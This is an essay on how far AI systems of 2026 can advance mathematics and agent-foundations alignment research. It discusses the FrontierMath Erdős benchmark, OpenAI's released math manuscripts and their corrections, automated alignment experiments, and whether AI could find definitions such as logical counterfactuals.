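Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 conjectures based on questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogs Erdős's problems, picked them from the 652 still open in August. He chose them for interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). An AI model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof in Lean that a separate program accepts.

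OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. Each solution cost between $200 and $250 and took 15 or 16 hours. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, and the total cost exceeded $220,000. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved. That count includes solutions by anyone at any cost, so it isn't comparable with Astra's score of two.

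Many of the 17 came from a single release. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all by an unreleased model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers roughly one problem, the model produced results OpenAI thought worth publishing on about 9% of the problems.

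The manuscripts need checking. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) notes that OpenAI had put 300 of the main results into Lean, and a company representative said that about half the results had gone out without full verification. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises against accepting claims that a single agent solved these problems in one try until others can repeat them. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs, which doesn't affect whether a proof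 is correct if Lean accepts it and the conjecture is stated correctly.

People also disagree about how original the results are. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes most AI advances in mathematics as either counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove or new applications of known techniques. Quanta Magazine reports that one AI solution used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Even AI systems limited to known techniques would have been enough for much of MIRI's work on proofs, which relied on fixed-point theorems mathematicians had known for decades.

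### Research with and without a score

Chen and colleagues tested AI systems on alignment research where success can be measured numerically. They chose ten known failures of language models, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and deception. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a way to retrain a small model, carry it out in about half an hour on one graphics processor, and see its score on three to five benchmarks.

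On all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. For seven of the failures, the team had collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The conditions were unequal, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

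The agents' methods were often similar. On sycophancy, 98% of them retrained the model on its own better answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another AI model rated as novel, the agents found a much better method for power seeking but a worse one for sycophancy. The human ideas scored no higher for novelty than the ideas the agents produced without this requirement. Still, the similarity bears on the earlier worry about researchers who share an assumption, because a thousand copies of one model could easily share more assumptions than four people in an office.

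In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with no score to optimize. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data no longer resemble the old. Each agent had one question, six days and $3,000 for model use. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

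The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But the agents dropped the most ambitious of them within ten hours, after small, weak tests, and never fundamentally changed direction again. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When reviews by other AI systems pointed out basic flaws, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

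Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and had their own answers to the same questions. Stronger models have come out since, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on a repeat of one question. The failures are still relevant to agent foundations, because searching for a definition consists largely of abandoning attempts and starting again. Garrabrant gave up his first proposal, then failed for about six months to pass his own test.

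### AI systems in agent foundations

The few accounts from people who work on agent foundations describe modest benefits from AI. In the LessWrong thread *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a member of one small team wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had recently begun to speed up the team's coding dramatically. Otherwise, the team still used AI as "mostly Google Search Plus Plus", to find known facts relevant to their problem. An earlier reply said that models occasionally combined such facts to complete a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. It said they were almost always useless for anything new, producing text that sounded relevant but made no sense. Both accounts are impressions, with no count of successes and failures.

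Kearns and Roth, who work in the neighboring field of machine learning theory, are more enthusiastic. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026), they report that AI tools can write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. The two accounts are compatible, since a researcher who can supply a sketch has already found the idea.

At least one recent piece of work close to the agenda used AI in this way. "Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory", an October 2026 post listed in the LessWrong.ru (2026) news feed, comes from a training program in which Richard Ngo mentored the author. It concerns agents that get stuck in bad arrangements with their own future selves, much like the agent that presses the red button twice for $5 because it expects to press red the other time. Under the usual test, a strategy passes if the player would not gain by departing from it once. Pressing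 red twice passes because a single green press yields nothing. The author studies variants of this test and says that AI helped substantially with the mathematics. The post builds on a toy model of self-sabotage that the author had already published, so the AI had a formal starting point. Demski and Kosoy don't appear to have published similar accounts.

### A precise question and a vague one

Only two of the eight open problems listed earlier have precise statements. One is Levine's question about Löb's theorem: if □*X* → *X* has a proof of *k* symbols, how long might the shortest proof of *X* be?

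The usual proof of the theorem suggests that the answer is a bound of the form *ck*ᵈ. A proof of *X* can copy out the *k* symbols it was given and derive from them the auxiliary sentence *S*. It then has to show, within the system, that *S* has a proof, which it can do by writing that proof down and checking it line by line. The check is longer than the proof it covers, but its length should grow only as a fixed power of that proof's length. Nobody has found values of *c* and *d* small enough for a programmer to use.

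An AI system needs this as a statement it can prove or refute. Write ⊢ₙ for "proves in at most *n* symbols". Someone would fix a proof system *T*, choose *c* and *d*, and ask whether

$$\text{for all }X\text{ and }k:\quad T\vdash_{k}(\Box X\to X)\ \Longrightarrow\ T\vdash_{ck^{d}}X.$$

Smaller values make the same question harder. Epoch AI handled the Hadwiger–Nelson problem similarly. That problem asks for the fewest colors needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each of the three possible answers.

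An AI system of late 2026 could probably make progress on Levine's question. Duclaux and colleagues have already specified a proof system for programs of this kind and checked results about it in Lean. Few people have worked on the question, and Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems that had attracted little attention were solved with modest effort. The main risk is the amount of work needed to formalize everything the proof relies on. One AI disproof that filled 18 pages in prose took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because the Lean library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. But even if the AI system succeeded, a programmer would learn only how far FairBot has to search.

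The same procedure fails for logical counterfactuals. Suppose a researcher wants a function *C* that takes an agent's program, a world's program and a possible output, and returns what would happen if the agent gave that output. The researcher can state in Lean that such a function exists, but not that it is correct, because nobody knows how to define "correct". The researcher could require *C* to return $10 for taking the $10 bill, but a trivial method that replaces every call to the agent in the world's program with the chosen output would pass that test. This method fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a rewritten copy of the agent, because it leaves that copy unchanged.

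The researcher could then require *C* to treat a rewritten copy like the original. But no program can decide in general whether two programs always give the same output, and in cases like MacAskill's calculator, people disagree about whether two devices compute the same function at all. An AI system could propose hundreds of functions that pass every example people agree on but differ from one another on the rest. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when their agents optimized for a single benchmark and the improvement didn't generalize. They could add more benchmarks because they knew what good behavior looked like, but the researcher here doesn't know that.

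### Could AI systems find the definitions?

Garrabrant's own dates give a rough idea of how much cheap proofs would have helped with the agenda's biggest success.

| Period | Work | Months | Pass-or-fail target? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2013 to September 2014 | Looking for a good way to give sentences probabilities | 15 | No |
| September 2014 to March 2015 | Passing the Benford test | 6 | Yes |
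| March to April 2015 | Choosing the next goal | 1 | No |
| April 2015 to February 2016 | Combining the Benford test with coherence in the limit | 10 | Yes |
| February to September 2016 | Deriving the consequences and writing the paper | 7 | Mostly |

If AI systems had instantly done only the last stage, the project would have taken 32 months instead of 39. If they had instantly done all 23 months of work that had a target, it would have taken 16 months and been about 2.4 times as fast. The second estimate is probably too optimistic, because Garrabrant found the final condition while struggling to combine the two properties and might have missed it if a machine had given him a working algorithm.

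*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect definitions to remain hard. Some alignment research tasks are fuzzy, and people judge the results unreliably. If AI agents do this work, their output can look compelling and still contain a serious error that neither people nor other agents spot. Lean can reject an incorrect proof, but it cannot check whether a definition of manipulation is right, so it would accept valid proofs based on a wrong one. For MIRI's purposes, a wrong definition could be worse than none, because designers would trust a system that they should not.

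However, people can sometimes recognize a good definition without having a test in advance. Researchers saw the value of Garrabrant's condition as they found that it implied properties they had wanted for years. An AI system could propose conditions, try to derive a list of desired properties from each in Lean, and show people only the conditions that imply many of them. This would work best where such a list exists, as it did for logical uncertainty by 2016. Logical counterfactuals have only a handful of examples, some disputed. Writing a list for them would itself be progress, and AI systems could help by searching for cases where two plausible requirements conflict.

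Alex Altair, in the essay *Agent foundations*, is fairly sure that a natural concept of a corrigible agent exists. Altair compares the search for such concepts to Alan Turing's work on computation, which drew on his experience with computing but not on experiments. If Altair is right, nothing in principle prevents a machine from finding the concept. But the evidence from 2026 consists almost entirely of AI systems answering questions that people had already posed.

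A fair test would be hard to build from published results, since every current model has been trained on text about logical induction. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using unpublished papers, and MIRI could do the same with its private research. If that research includes a definition that took months to find, MIRI could give an AI system only the informal question its researchers began with and see whether the system arrives at the same definition or a better one.
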